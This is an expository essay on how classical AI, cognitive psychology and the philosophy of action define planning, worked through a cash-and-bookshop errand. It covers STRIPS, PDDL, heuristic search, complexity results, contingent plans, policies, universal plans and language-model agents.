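# Definitions of planning in classical AI, cognitive psychology and the philosophy of action

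## What a definition of planning has to settle

Planning, in the loosest sense, is thinking in advance about what to do. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy define it more precisely, but their definitions do not agree. A small errand can illustrate the differences.

Ana is at home and has no cash. She wants to buy a book from a shop that takes only cash, and she wants to be home again afterwards. The bank has a cash machine. So she can go to the bank, withdraw money, go to the shop, buy the book and go home. If she goes to the shop before the bank, she won't be able to pay for the book.

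"Ana is planning" can mean three things. She may be working out the steps of a trip to the bookshop, such as what she needs, where to get it and what has to come first. She may be imagining how the trip might go, without yet putting anything in order. Or she may have decided to go. English marks this last sense with an infinitive, since "Ana is planning to go to the bookshop" can be true while she is washing up and thinking about something else, and even before she has realised that she has no cash. Any of the three can hold without the others. Ana can work out the whole trip for a neighbour and stay at home herself, or she can be determined to go without having thought about how. Some psychologists name these activities separately and reserve "planning" for organising steps, but ordinary speech and much technical writing do not.

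### Where the definitions come from

Errands like Ana's are an old example in artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed a program that would work out how to get its user from a desk at home to the airport. Its premises were facts (the desk is at home, and so is the car), rules about where one can walk or drive, and a statement of what the user wanted. From these the program would deduce that the user should walk to the car and then drive. About a decade later, a group at the research institute SRI in California was building Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a program to find the sequences of actions Shakey needed. AI researchers call such a program a planner. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) stated the problem in what had by then become its classical form: find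 a sequence of actions that turns a given initial state of the world into one of a set of goal states, where only the actions of a single agent change anything. A state here is a complete description of the world at a moment, in whatever terms the problem uses. Fikes and Nilsson were asking an engineering question, how to get a machine to compute such a sequence at all.

Psychologists in the same years wanted to know what people do. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) set out to explain which processes people use to solve problems and what mechanisms perform them. Their explanation was a computer program that looked for proofs in elementary logic, and they compared its behaviour with that of a person facing the same problems. They stressed that the program searched selectively, as people do, rather than using a computer's speed to try every possibility.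 That difference matters to a psychologist, though an engineer with a fast enough machine could ignore it. Two years later, in *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) asked more broadly what connects knowing something to acting on it.

The philosophical account most relevant here came later and began with a different question. Bratman (1987) asked how our picture of the mind changes if we take seriously the intentions people have about the future. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) asked why people form such intentions instead of waiting to decide until the time comes. He answered that people cannot do all their thinking at the moment of action, and that they need to coordinate their own activities and to coordinate with one another.

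These traditions influenced one another. When Fikes came to SRI in 1969, he knew the approach of the General Problem Solver well, a program that Newell and Simon had offered as a simulation of human thought, and he and Nilsson modelled their own program on it. *Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990), a collection of AI papers, opens its chapter "Beginnings" with Newell and Simon's article on the General Problem Solver. Bratman wrote *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) with two members of SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center. The paper observes that each research tradition had tended to concern itself with a different facet of rational behaviour. It describes what AI researchers called "the planning problem" as the problem of automating means-end reasoning, which is finding steps towards a goal that is already fixed. Decision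 theorists took the alternatives as given and asked how to weigh them. A rational agent has to do both while the world changes around it.

On that reading, the definitions partly cover different parts of planning, but they are hard to combine because each group used the word "planning" for its own part. In the same year, Agre and Chapman (1988) complained in *What are plans for?* that the word was "being stretched in many different directions at once", so far that many people seemed to mean no more by it than acting sensibly.

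Two more senses have appeared since. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, planning usually means working out what to do with a world model, a representation that predicts what state will follow an action, rather than acting directly on tendencies built up in training. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of learned numerical settings, use the word more narrowly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines a network as planning when it already encodes something it is going to write later and that encoding influences what it writes on the way there. The only actions in this sense are the words written, much as when a poet picks the rhyme before beginning the line.

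### Five questions to put to a definition

Most of the disagreement among these senses comes down to how one answers five questions.

1. What does planning start from? McCarthy's program would have drawn on facts, rules and a want. One can be stricter and demand a complete description of the situation together with every action open to the planner, or laxer and let the planner begin with gaps in what it knows. Earlier decisions may also belong among the starting materials. If Ana has already settled on going out this morning, that narrows what she still has to think about.

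2. What process is it? Searching among possible sequences is one candidate, and picturing outcomes and making up one's mind are others. The awkward case is routine. If Ana makes this trip every Saturday and turns towards the bank from habit, she ends up with the book without having considered anything. Nilsson and Fikes ran into a version of this and dealt with it in a footnote. Many problems, they granted, need no search, because someone can write a specialised program to solve them. They counted such programs among the actions that a planner strings together, which keeps the word "planning" for the stringing.

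3. What does it produce? For Ana it might be a list of five steps in order. It might be a list with a branch in it, in case the cash machine is out of order, or just the decision to get the book today, with the route and the money left for later. Someone who thinks of planning mainly as imagining may not expect a list at all.

4. What makes it good? The obvious test is whether the steps would work if Ana carried them out. But one can judge the result or the way she reached it, and these come apart: she might hit on the right order by a lucky guess, which would leave her with a good plan and say little for her planning. The psychologist has a further standard, whether a proposed account of the process matches what people do. A philosopher may want to know whether the plan fits with everything else Ana intends and believes.

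5. Must the planner be committed to the result? When Ana works out the trip for her neighbour, she has solved the classical problem completely, since its statement mentions an initial state, actions and goal states and has no place for anyone's resolve. Bratman and colleagues drew the line elsewhere. They reserved the word "plan" for what an agent has actually adopted, and by that usage Ana has no plan to go anywhere.

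Several well-known definitions leave some of these open. This is harmless while everyone using a definition is building the same kind of program or running the same kind of experiment, but it causes problems when people apply the definition to something it was not made for.

### Language models and the agents built on them

The main such case at present is the language model, a program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and returns another. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function *f* : *T* → Δ(*T*). Here *T* is the set of all sequences, up to some maximum length, of tokens (words and pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary, and Δ(*T*) is the set of probability distributions over *T*. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and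 the user sees a reply sampled from that distribution. In practice, the usual kind of model composes the reply one token at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on all the text so far. Those probabilities come from training, mainly on a vast quantity of existing writing.

This definition does not refer to states, actions or goals. Someone who types in Ana's errand may well get back the right five steps in the right order. The program may have found them by something like a search, or it may have reproduced a pattern from the many accounts of errands in its training text, and the reply would read the same either way.

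Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning to write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. In this text, known as the model's written reasoning, the model may break the problem up, try something, reject it and try again. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of such models. Liu and colleagues compare written reasoning to the "think aloud" method in psychology, where the experimenter asks people to speak their thoughts while they work on a problem. Newell and colleagues held that thinking aloud is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is, and that what one may infer from it about other processes inside the subject is a separate question. They could answer that question easily for their own program, because they had written its internal steps and could determine exactly how the printed record corresponded to them. Nobody wrote a language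 model's internal steps in that way, so its written reasoning is closer to what people say when they think aloud, and is evidence of uncertain quality about what goes on inside the model.

An agent built on a language model combines the model with ordinary software, which gives it an instruction and a set of tools, such as a web search, a database or a program that runs code. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there, often for many rounds. Designers commonly add a memory that lasts from one round to the next. Such an agent could run an errand like Ana's, in a simulated town or on a bookseller's website, and the results returned along the way would show whether the money was there. A model that only answers a prompt can describe the errand but receives no results from it.

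Some designers go further and divide the work among several language models. Liu and colleagues describe a design with separate modules for breaking up the task, proposing actions, watching for errors, predicting the next state, evaluating and coordinating. If planning happens in such a system, it is not obvious whether to credit it to the models or to the people who designed the modules. The same article gives the typical view of planning in cognitive science as "reasoning about what to do", citing both the psychologists' 1960 book and Bratman's 1987 book. That definition may be all a designer needs, but it combines two accounts that disagree about commitment. An agent that reasons well about what to do might still drop its plan at the next distraction.

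Researchers have disagreed since 2022 over whether systems of these kinds plan. *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022) contrasts planning with the direct prediction of text and proposes handing the planning to a separate symbolic program. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) likewise argues that language models on their own fail at deliberate planning, because they lack an internal world model. Its remedy, however, is to use the language model as the world model inside a tree search, which explores possible sequences of steps. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* allows that a single model can plan as it writes, without a search program around it. The two sides may mean different things by planning, since a system could search for a sequence of actions without encoding a word still to come, or the reverse.

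## Classical AI: finding a path from a start state to a goal state

Classical AI defines planning as the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a start state to a goal state. The definition does not specify how a planner finds the sequence.

*Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describes the structure of a planning problem as a graph in which each point is a state, each arrow is an action leading from one state to another, and a plan is a path. The graph for a problem of realistic size is too large to draw, because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Researchers therefore write down the facts and actions, which together define the graph.

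### The formal problem

A classical planning problem has four parts, (*F*, *A*, *s*₀, *G*):

- *F* is a finite set of facts, each of which can be true or false.
- *A* is a finite set of actions.
- *s*₀, the start state, is the set of facts that are true at the beginning.
- *G*, the goal, is the set of facts that have to be true at the end.

A state is a subset of *F*. The facts in it are true and all the others are false. Each action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must be true before anyone can carry it out. It also has a list of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a list of facts that it makes false, del(*a*). If pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, the state that follows is

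result(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

In words, the new state is *s* with the deleted facts removed and the added facts put in. Facts that the action neither adds nor deletes stay the same. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and applying the rule to each action in turn gives the states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. The plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true in the state just before it and *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ. Other facts may also be true in the final state, so a problem can have many goal states.

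Definitions differ on what happens when an action's preconditions are false. In *The FF Planning System*, Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) leave the result undefined, so a sequence containing such an action is not a plan for the problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) says the action has no effect. Under Bylander's rule, Ana could start by "buying" the book in her own kitchen, then run the errand properly, and the whole sequence would count as a solution. The same problems are solvable under either rule, because actions that have no effect can be removed. The stricter rule is closer to what people expect of a plan, and "valid" has the stricter sense from here on.

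The definition assumes that the planner knows the start state completely, that every action has exactly one outcome and that the goal is fixed before planning begins. It also assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the planner need not account for other agents. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, adds that actions do not overlap, that the problem has no explicit representation of time and that every action costs the same. For Ana this means that the cash machine works, nobody else buys the last copy, and she doesn't decide halfway that she wants a magazine instead. Nau grants that most real environments violate these assumptions, but considers this acceptable as long as the resulting errors are infrequent and do no great harm.

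### The errand written out

Five facts are enough for the errand: at-home, at-bank, at-shop, has-cash and has-book. The start state is {at-home} and the goal is {at-home, has-book}. Six of the eight actions are walks from one of the three places to another.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| go from *x* to *y* | at-*x* | at-*y* | at-*x* |
| withdraw | at-bank | has-cash | nothing |
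| buy | at-shop, has-cash | has-book | has-cash |

Buying uses up the cash because the table defines the action that way. Someone who expected Ana to get change could have defined it differently, and a planner could not have determined which version was right.

Five facts give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Most of them are nonsense, with Ana in two places at once or nowhere. No rule forbids them, but she can never get into one, because each walk deletes the old location as it adds the new one. That leaves three places, with or without cash and with or without the book, which makes 12 reachable states. The shortest plan has five actions:

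1. Go from home to the bank: {at-bank}
2. Withdraw: {at-bank, has-cash}
3. Go from the bank to the shop: {at-shop, has-cash}
4. Buy: {at-shop, has-book}
5. Go from the shop to home: {at-home, has-book}

One can write down 8⁵ = 32,768 different sequences of five actions, and this is the only valid plan among them.

### Ways of finding the plan

Forward search begins at the start state and applies every action whose preconditions are true. From home Ana can go to the bank or to the shop. At the shop without cash, she can only leave for places the search has already reached. At the bank she can withdraw cash, which gives a new state. She can then walk home, where she can do nothing new, or to the shop, where she can buy the book. From there she can walk home with the book, and the search stops. If the planner explores all states one action away, then all those two actions away, and so on, it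 encounters at least eight of the 12 reachable states before it finishes.

Backward search starts from the goal and looks for an action that could have come last. The action must add at least one condition the goal requires and delete none. The conditions that must hold before it are the rest of the goal plus the action's own preconditions. Walking home from the shop is a candidate, and it leaves {at-shop, has-book} to achieve. Buying could have come just before that, which leaves {at-shop, has-cash}. The steps before that are the walk from the bank, which leaves {at-bank, has-cash}; the withdrawal, which leaves {at-bank}; and the walk from home, which leaves {at-home}. Since {at-home} is true at the start, the search ends, and the plan is these steps in reverse order.

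This search can also lead to dead ends. The rule would also allow buying to be the last action, but Ana would then have to be at home and at the shop at the same time just before it. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but a planner needs an extra check to recognise it, or it will waste time looking for ways to bring it about.

Neither direction is practical in a large problem without some guide to where to look first. A heuristic provides this by estimating how many actions separate a state from the goal. A programmer can devise the estimate by hand for a single puzzle, but a general planner has to compute it from the problem description. Planners of the late 1990s did this by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions add facts but never delete any. In this version, Ana is still "at home" after she has walked to the bank. She can therefore have the book and be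 at home after four actions: go to the bank, withdraw money, go to the shop and buy the book. The estimate for the start state is 4, but the true distance is 5 because she also has to walk home.

*The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) notes that any plan that works with deletions also works without them, so the shortest plan for the easier problem is never longer than the shortest plan for the real one. Researchers call an estimate admissible if it never exceeds the true distance. The table gives the estimate and the true distance for the states that matter in the errand.

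| State | True distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| at home (start) | 5 | 4 |
| at the bank | 4 | 4 |
| at the shop | 5 | 4 |
| at the bank with cash | 3 | 3 |
| at home with cash | 3 | 2 |
| at the shop with cash | 2 | 2 |
| at the shop with the book | 1 | 1 |
| at home with the book | 0 | 0 |

The estimate doesn't help with Ana's first decision, because the bank and the shop both get a 4. It becomes useful as the town grows. If there were also a café that had nothing to do with the errand, the estimate for being there would be 5, so a planner would try the bank and the shop before the café.

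Finding the shortest plan is hard even in the easier problem, so planners estimate its length. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes HSP, a planner that estimates separately how many actions it takes to make each fact true. A fact that is already true gets 0. Any other fact gets 1 plus the sum of the estimates for the preconditions of the action that adds it, using the action with the lowest sum. At the start, being at the bank gets 1, being at the shop 1, having cash 2 and having the book 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Being at home gets 0, so the sum for the goal is again 4. Using the largest precondition estimate instead of the sum gives 3, which is less informative but never exceeds the true number of actions.

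The sum can be too high. Hoffmann and Nebel give an example with two goals that depend on the same precondition. Three actions are enough to reach both goals, but adding up the number of actions each goal needs counts the precondition twice and gives 4. Their planner, FF, constructs a plan for the easier problem and counts its actions, which gives 3.

HSP always moved to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate, breaking ties at random. In the first round of a planning competition in 1998, it solved 82 of 140 problems, against 63 or 64 for each of its three rivals, but it often took longer or returned longer plans. The rivals built other structures from the problem instead of searching from state to state, and one of them turned these structures into formulas of logic.

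The question of whether the errand has a plan of exactly five actions can be translated into logic. The translation uses one variable for each fact at each of the six moments before, between and after the actions, and one for each possible action at each of the five steps, which makes 30 + 40 = 70 true-or-false variables. Its formulas state that the start facts hold at the first moment and the goal facts at the last, that an action requires its preconditions and brings about its effects, that facts otherwise persist, and that only one action happens at a time. A general program for logical satisfiability then searches for values that make all the formulas true. There are none for a plan of four steps, but there is one solution for five, and the action variables that are true in it give the plan. Hoffmann and Nebel report that Kautz and Selman, two of the method's inventors, predicted that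 progress in such programs would make research on planning methods superfluous.

An older approach, more common than state-by-state search until the 1990s, works on unfinished plans. It begins with only the start state and the goal. The goal includes has-book, which isn't true at the start, so the planner inserts "buy". Buying requires cash, so the planner inserts "withdraw" somewhere before it, then adds the walks because each action has to happen in the right place. When one action would undo a condition that another still requires, the planner constrains their order. For example, the withdrawal requires being at the bank, so it must come before leaving the bank. The planner can leave two actions unordered when their order doesn't matter, although in the errand the constraints fix the order of all five.

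These methods work so differently that a definition of planning based on process would cover only some of them. Satisfiability solving does not step through states in sequence, and a search through unfinished plans may have no definite current state. The methods are grouped together because they accept the same problems and the same plans count as valid answers.

### Sound, complete and optimal

"Valid" applies to a plan. Three other terms describe how a planner behaves across all the problems one might give it, though one of them also applies to plans.

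A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid. A program that printed Ana's five steps in reply to any request would be unsound, because those steps solve her errand but would be wrong for nearly every other problem. A program that never returned a plan would be sound but useless.

A planner is complete if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. HSP was not complete. It could keep moving among states with equally good estimates or reach a dead end, and it restarted after too long without improvement. Bonet and Geffner replaced its search with one that keeps a list of untried alternatives and can return to them. The new planner, HSP2, was complete and performed better than HSP.

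An optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost, which means the fewest actions when every action costs the same. An optimal planner returns only optimal plans. Nau calls a plan minimal if it has no superfluous step, which is a weaker property. For example, Ana could walk to the shop, walk to the bank, withdraw money, walk back to the shop, buy the book and go home. None of these six actions can be dropped, because each one sets up the next, so the plan is minimal. It isn't optimal, because a shorter plan exists. HSP2 gives up optimality for speed. It ranks states by the number of actions taken so far plus five times the estimated number still to come, which drives the search towards the goal but often makes the plan longer.

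### Easy to check, hard to find

Checking a plan takes little work. A checker steps through the actions from the start state, confirming that each action's preconditions hold in the current state and then updating the state. At the end, it confirms that the goal facts hold. The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a valid plan exists at all is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power) with the size of the problem's description. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class, and every other problem in the class can be efficiently rewritten as a case of it. A fast general method for planning would therefore solve all of them quickly. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, though Bylander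 pointed out that nobody had proved this.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that planning needs only modest memory. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, because cutting out the loop would shorten it, so with *n* facts it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. To check whether a plan of at most *N* actions leads from one state to another, the computer tries every possible halfway state and checks each half in the same way, with a limit of *N*/2 actions. Repeated halving reaches single actions after about *n* rounds. The search takes an enormous amount of time, but the computer stores only a few states per round and reuses the same memory for each new guess.

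The other half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in the class. Bylander translated any computation on a Turing machine with a limited tape into a planning problem. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The facts in the planning problem describe the symbol at each position, where the machine is reading and its internal state. Each step the machine can take becomes three planning actions, and the goal is "the machine accepts". A valid plan then exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. So a planner that could always quickly decide whether a plan exists could also quickly determine the outcome of any such computation.

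The result holds even for simple actions with at most two preconditions and two effects, and every action in the errand is within that limit. The difficulty comes from actions undoing one another's results over a large number of states. The errand has 12 reachable states, but 60 facts, each true or false, allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations. Some problems also have no short solution, so writing down or checking the plan takes a very long time.

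Deciding whether a plan exists is easy if actions have only positive preconditions and never delete anything, which is why the estimate described earlier can be computed. Finding the shortest plan is still hard, so HSP and FF approximate it.

Bylander also noted that the results hold for every kind of planner, whether deliberative, reactive or hierarchical (working from a rough plan down to details), but they concern the worst case. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all the test domains then in use, a planner could in principle find a valid plan in polynomial time if it did not have to be the shortest. FF did well by exploiting the features that made those domains easy.

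Bylander also applied the result to the study of minds, arguing that an intractable theory cannot explain intelligence because no creature has time for the computation. If people are solving the classical problem when they run errands, they must have methods that work on the cases they meet and would fail on others.

### STRIPS and PDDL

The add and delete lists come from STRIPS, the planner that Nilsson and Fikes described in a technical note in 1970 and a journal article the next year. An earlier program at SRI, by Cordell Green, had treated planning as proving a theorem. This required axioms for what each action leaves unchanged as well as for what it changes. For the errand, one axiom would have to state that walking from the bank to the shop does not empty Ana's purse, another that it does not make a book disappear, and so on for each action and each fact. AI researchers call this the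 frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it by adopting the convention that an action changes only what its lists mention.

They called a state a "world model". It was richer than a set of facts because it consisted of statements in formal logic, from which a theorem prover could derive others. They used the theorem prover only within a state, to determine whether an action was possible or the goal was true. To search from state to state, they followed the method of the General Problem Solver, looking for differences between the current state and the goal and for actions that would reduce them.

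In one worked example for STRIPS, a robot is at place *a*, box B is at *b* and box C is at *c*. The goal is to have B at *k* and C anywhere but *c*. STRIPS first plans for the robot to go to *c* and push C away, leaving the destination open. The robot must then be beside B to push it to *k*, so STRIPS sets *b* as the destination of the first push, which also brings the robot to B. The finished plan has three actions: go to *c*, push C to *b*, and push B to *k*.

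Looking back in 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and it was years before others gave it a precise meaning. The simpler version in general use today keeps the lists but replaces the original's logical statements with plain facts.

STRIPS problems became a common currency only when planners could read the same files. For the 1998 competition a committee wrote a standard language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) describe in *PDDL*. In it, buying the book looks like this:

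```
(:action buy
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-shop) (has-cash))
  :effect (and (has-book) (not (has-cash))))
```

PDDL marks deleted facts with "not" among an action's effects instead of using a separate delete list. The domain definition contains the actions, and the problem definition contains a particular start state and goal, so Ana's neighbour could reuse the domain with a different starting place. In the manual's example, a briefcase with a pay cheque in it and a dictionary have to get to the office while the cheque stays at home. Moving the briefcase moves whatever is inside, so a valid plan has to take the cheque out first.

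The committee wanted the language to express the "physics" of a domain and to leave out advice about how to solve problems in it. They admitted that this gave the notation an "almost perverse aura of neutrality". It also means that a PDDL file defines which plans are valid before any planner runs, so a separate program, called a verifier, can check a planner's output regardless of how the planner works.

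Later versions of PDDL relaxed some of the classical assumptions, according to *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the field's main conference. PDDL 2.1, for the 2002 competition, added numbers and actions that take time. PDDL 3.0, for the 2006 competition, added preferences, which a plan may fail to satisfy, though this lowers its quality.

### What the definition leaves out

The planner is given the goal as part of its input. In Ana's case, someone has already decided that she should end up at home with a book, and the planner cannot assess whether the book is worth the walk. Costs and preferences let it compare plans, but whoever writes the problem supplies those too.

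Solving a planning problem also does not commit anyone to carrying out the plan. If a planner receives the errand and then a second problem with the same start state but the goal of ending up at the bank, it will return a valid plan for each. Ana would have to choose between the two plans, because she cannot end up both at home and at the bank. The planner does not have to choose, because it will not carry out either plan.

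Execution was a practical problem from the beginning. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator, the description STRIPS uses to plan, from the routine that actually moves the robot, and the two did not always match. When Shakey carried out a plan, it often reached a different state from the one STRIPS had predicted. Most differences were harmless. To identify the ones that mattered, Fikes and Nilsson worked back from the goal to find which facts the rest of the plan needed at each point. For example, after Ana has withdrawn the money, the remaining steps need her to be at the bank with cash, but they don't depend on whether it has started to rain.

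After every action, a monitoring program checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the last step could be taken successfully, then the last two, and so on back through the plan. If a friend gives Ana the book when she arrives at the shop, the monitor skips the purchase and sends her home. If the friend gives it to her at the bank before she has withdrawn anything, she can't yet take the last step, which is to walk home from the shop. The latest point at which the old plan still fits is the withdrawal, so she takes out money she no longer needs and walks to the shop, where the monitor skips the purchase and sends her home. A new plan would have taken her straight home from the bank. Fikes and Nilsson knew that such detours were possible and accepted them because they assumed that making a new plan took a lot of computation.

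## What planning produces: fixed sequences, branching plans and policies

The classical definition assumes that "withdraw" always gives Ana her cash. If the withdrawal can fail, her five-step plan can break down at the second step, and a fixed sequence of steps may no longer be the best output for a planner.

It can fail in two ways. The machine may be empty all morning without Ana knowing it, so her knowledge of the start state is incomplete. Or the machine may have plenty of cash but a worn card reader that accepts her card on some attempts and rejects it on others. Then she knows the state, but the action has two possible outcomes. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.2 in either case.

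### Four kinds of product

An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out regardless of what it observes on the way. McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, writes that this is feasible only for an agent with an excellent model of its world. Ana's five steps are an open-loop plan. If the machine has a 0.2 probability of being empty all morning, the plan gets her the book with probability 0.8. If it is empty, she arrives at the shop with no money, and the plan has no step for that situation.

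A conformant plan is an open-loop plan that works however the unknowns turn out. *Recent Advances in AI Planning* (Weld, 1999) describes a planner's output as a sequence of actions that achieves the goal in any world fitting the description of the start state. This requirement is harder to meet when the description leaves something open. Suppose there is a second cash machine at the station, and Ana knows that exactly one of the two has cash but not which. She can go to the bank, try to withdraw, go to the station, try to withdraw, go to the shop, buy the book and go home. One of the attempts does nothing, but she doesn't need to know which for the plan to work. If both machines might be empty, she has no conformant plan.

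A contingent plan has branches that depend on what the agent observes. Ana tries the cash machine at the bank, then goes to the shop if she gets cash and to the machine at the station if she doesn't. If each machine is empty with probability 0.2, independently of the other, both are empty with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she succeeds with probability 0.96. A fixed sequence that included both machines would succeed just as often, but on four trips out of five it would send her to the station when she already had cash.

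A policy gives an action for every state the agent may find itself in, apart from those where it has already reached the goal. Of the errand's 12 reachable states, two are goal states, since Ana may end up at home with the book and either with or without cash. Five rules cover the other ten:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| has the book, not at home | go home |
| no book, has cash, not at the shop | go to the shop |
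| no book, has cash, at the shop | buy |
| no book, no cash, not at the bank | go to the bank |
| no book, no cash, at the bank | withdraw |

Ana can start from any row of this table. If a friend hands her the book at the bank, she follows the first row and goes straight home, without the detour that Shakey's monitor would have caused. If she loses her cash in the street, she follows the fourth row and goes back for more.

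The last row also makes her retry, because a failed attempt leaves her in the same state as before. With the worn card reader, each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, so the chance that she still has no cash after *n* attempts is 0.2ⁿ. This is 0.008 after three attempts and shrinks towards zero, so the policy succeeds with probability 1. She always makes one attempt, and with probability 0.2 she is then back where she began, so the average number of attempts, *E*, satisfies *E* = 1 + 0.2*E*, which gives 1.25.

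If the machine is empty and stays empty, the same row keeps her there indefinitely, and her chance of success is again 0.8. A policy can depend only on what its states record, so she needs a further fact, "found the bank's machine empty", and a row for it that sends her to the station.

### Guarantees without probabilities

The probabilities of an action's outcomes are often unknown. Researchers then list the possible outcomes and ask what a plan can guarantee. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) distinguish three kinds of plan in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*. Weak plans have some chance of reaching the goal, strong plans are certain to reach it, and strong cyclic plans reach it by trial and error.

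Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2022), in *FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, formally define an action *a* in a state *s* as having a set of possible next states, *F*(*a*, *s*), instead of one result. A policy π therefore allows many histories, or trajectories, depending on which outcomes occur.

- π is a strong solution if every trajectory it allows, followed as far as it goes, reaches a goal state.
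- π is a strong cyclic solution if, from every state it can lead to, it can still reach a goal state.

Suppose a clerk inside the bank always pays out. Trying the machine once and then asking the clerk is a strong solution. Retrying the worn card reader is strong cyclic but not strong, because it allows a trajectory in which the reader rejects the card forever.

Ruling out that trajectory requires assuming that outcomes are fair. A trajectory is fair if, whenever it passes through a state infinitely often, each possible next state also follows infinitely often. Ana's endless rejection is unfair because it passes through "at the bank without cash" infinitely often but never continues to "at the bank with cash". Rodriguez and colleagues prove that a policy is strong cyclic exactly when all its fair trajectories reach the goal. For a strong solution, they instead assume an adversary who may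 choose the worst outcome every time.

These categories are coarse, since the plan that works with probability 0.8 and the one that works with probability 0.96 both count as weak. The guarantee for a strong cyclic solution also depends on how the action is described. If someone described the empty machine as one that "may or may not pay out", the planner would return the retrying policy as guaranteed to succeed, but Ana would wait at the machine for ever on one trip in five. Rodriguez and colleagues make the fairness assumptions an explicit part of the problem, so those assumptions can differ between actions.

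### Whether a table of reactions is a plan

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner should produce something like Ana's table. The planner would receive a goal but no particular start state, so it could not commit to one course of events. It would work out a reaction to each anticipated situation, and the environment would determine which of these reactions the robot used. Schoppers called the result a universal plan and suggested that it compactly represents every classical plan.

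In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg doubted that universal plans could be represented compactly. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, and asked how large a circuit would be needed to compute one. With *n* independent yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations. If the robot has *a* basic actions and may take any combination of them, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. In a circuit of *g* gates, each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types, and each of the 2*g* + *a* connections can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. This gives at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)^(2*g*+*a*) designs. There are far fewer small circuits than universal plans, so most universal plans need very large circuits.

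Even a table that only decides whether to act grows rapidly with the number of sensors. By Ginsberg's formula, a typical yes-or-no table needs about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

In Ginsberg's first example, a robot stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" has to be ready for more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. His second came from Schoppers, who had imagined a baby wandering about and knocking over the robot's blocks. Ginsberg pointed out that if the baby kept moving the first block, he would not keep putting it back. He might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice could depend on whose baby it was, and a table would need entries for all these possibilities.

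In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit, as Ana's five rules do on a small scale. A system can also keep a record of what it has been doing, whereas Ginsberg's function depends only on the current sensor readings.

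To demonstrate this, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. Its decision-making part had 152 gates. One demonstration used 45 blocks, which could be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Blockhead moved a few markers around an image, using one to find the bottom block of the stack to be copied and another to find a loose block with the same letter. If anything lay on top of the loose block, Blockhead put it on the table without registering what it was. It then added the matching block to the copy, moved the first marker up one block and repeated the process.

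This convincingly answers the claim that such a system cannot solve the fruitcake problem. It answers Ginsberg's conclusion that an agent has to do some thinking on the spot less convincingly, because Blockhead moves its markers many times between one block and the next. That is work done on the spot, though its author would not call it planning. Also, a task with an obvious repeating procedure does not show that coping with the baby has one. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, took a middle position. Storing reactions in advance uses space to save time, and he thought either extreme was a mistake.

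In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) studied universal plans that reach the goal whenever it is reachable. They showed that such a plan can be fast or small but, for planning problems in general, not both, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The fast version is an enormous table, while the small one is an ordinary planner that works out a shortest plan at every step and returns only its first action.

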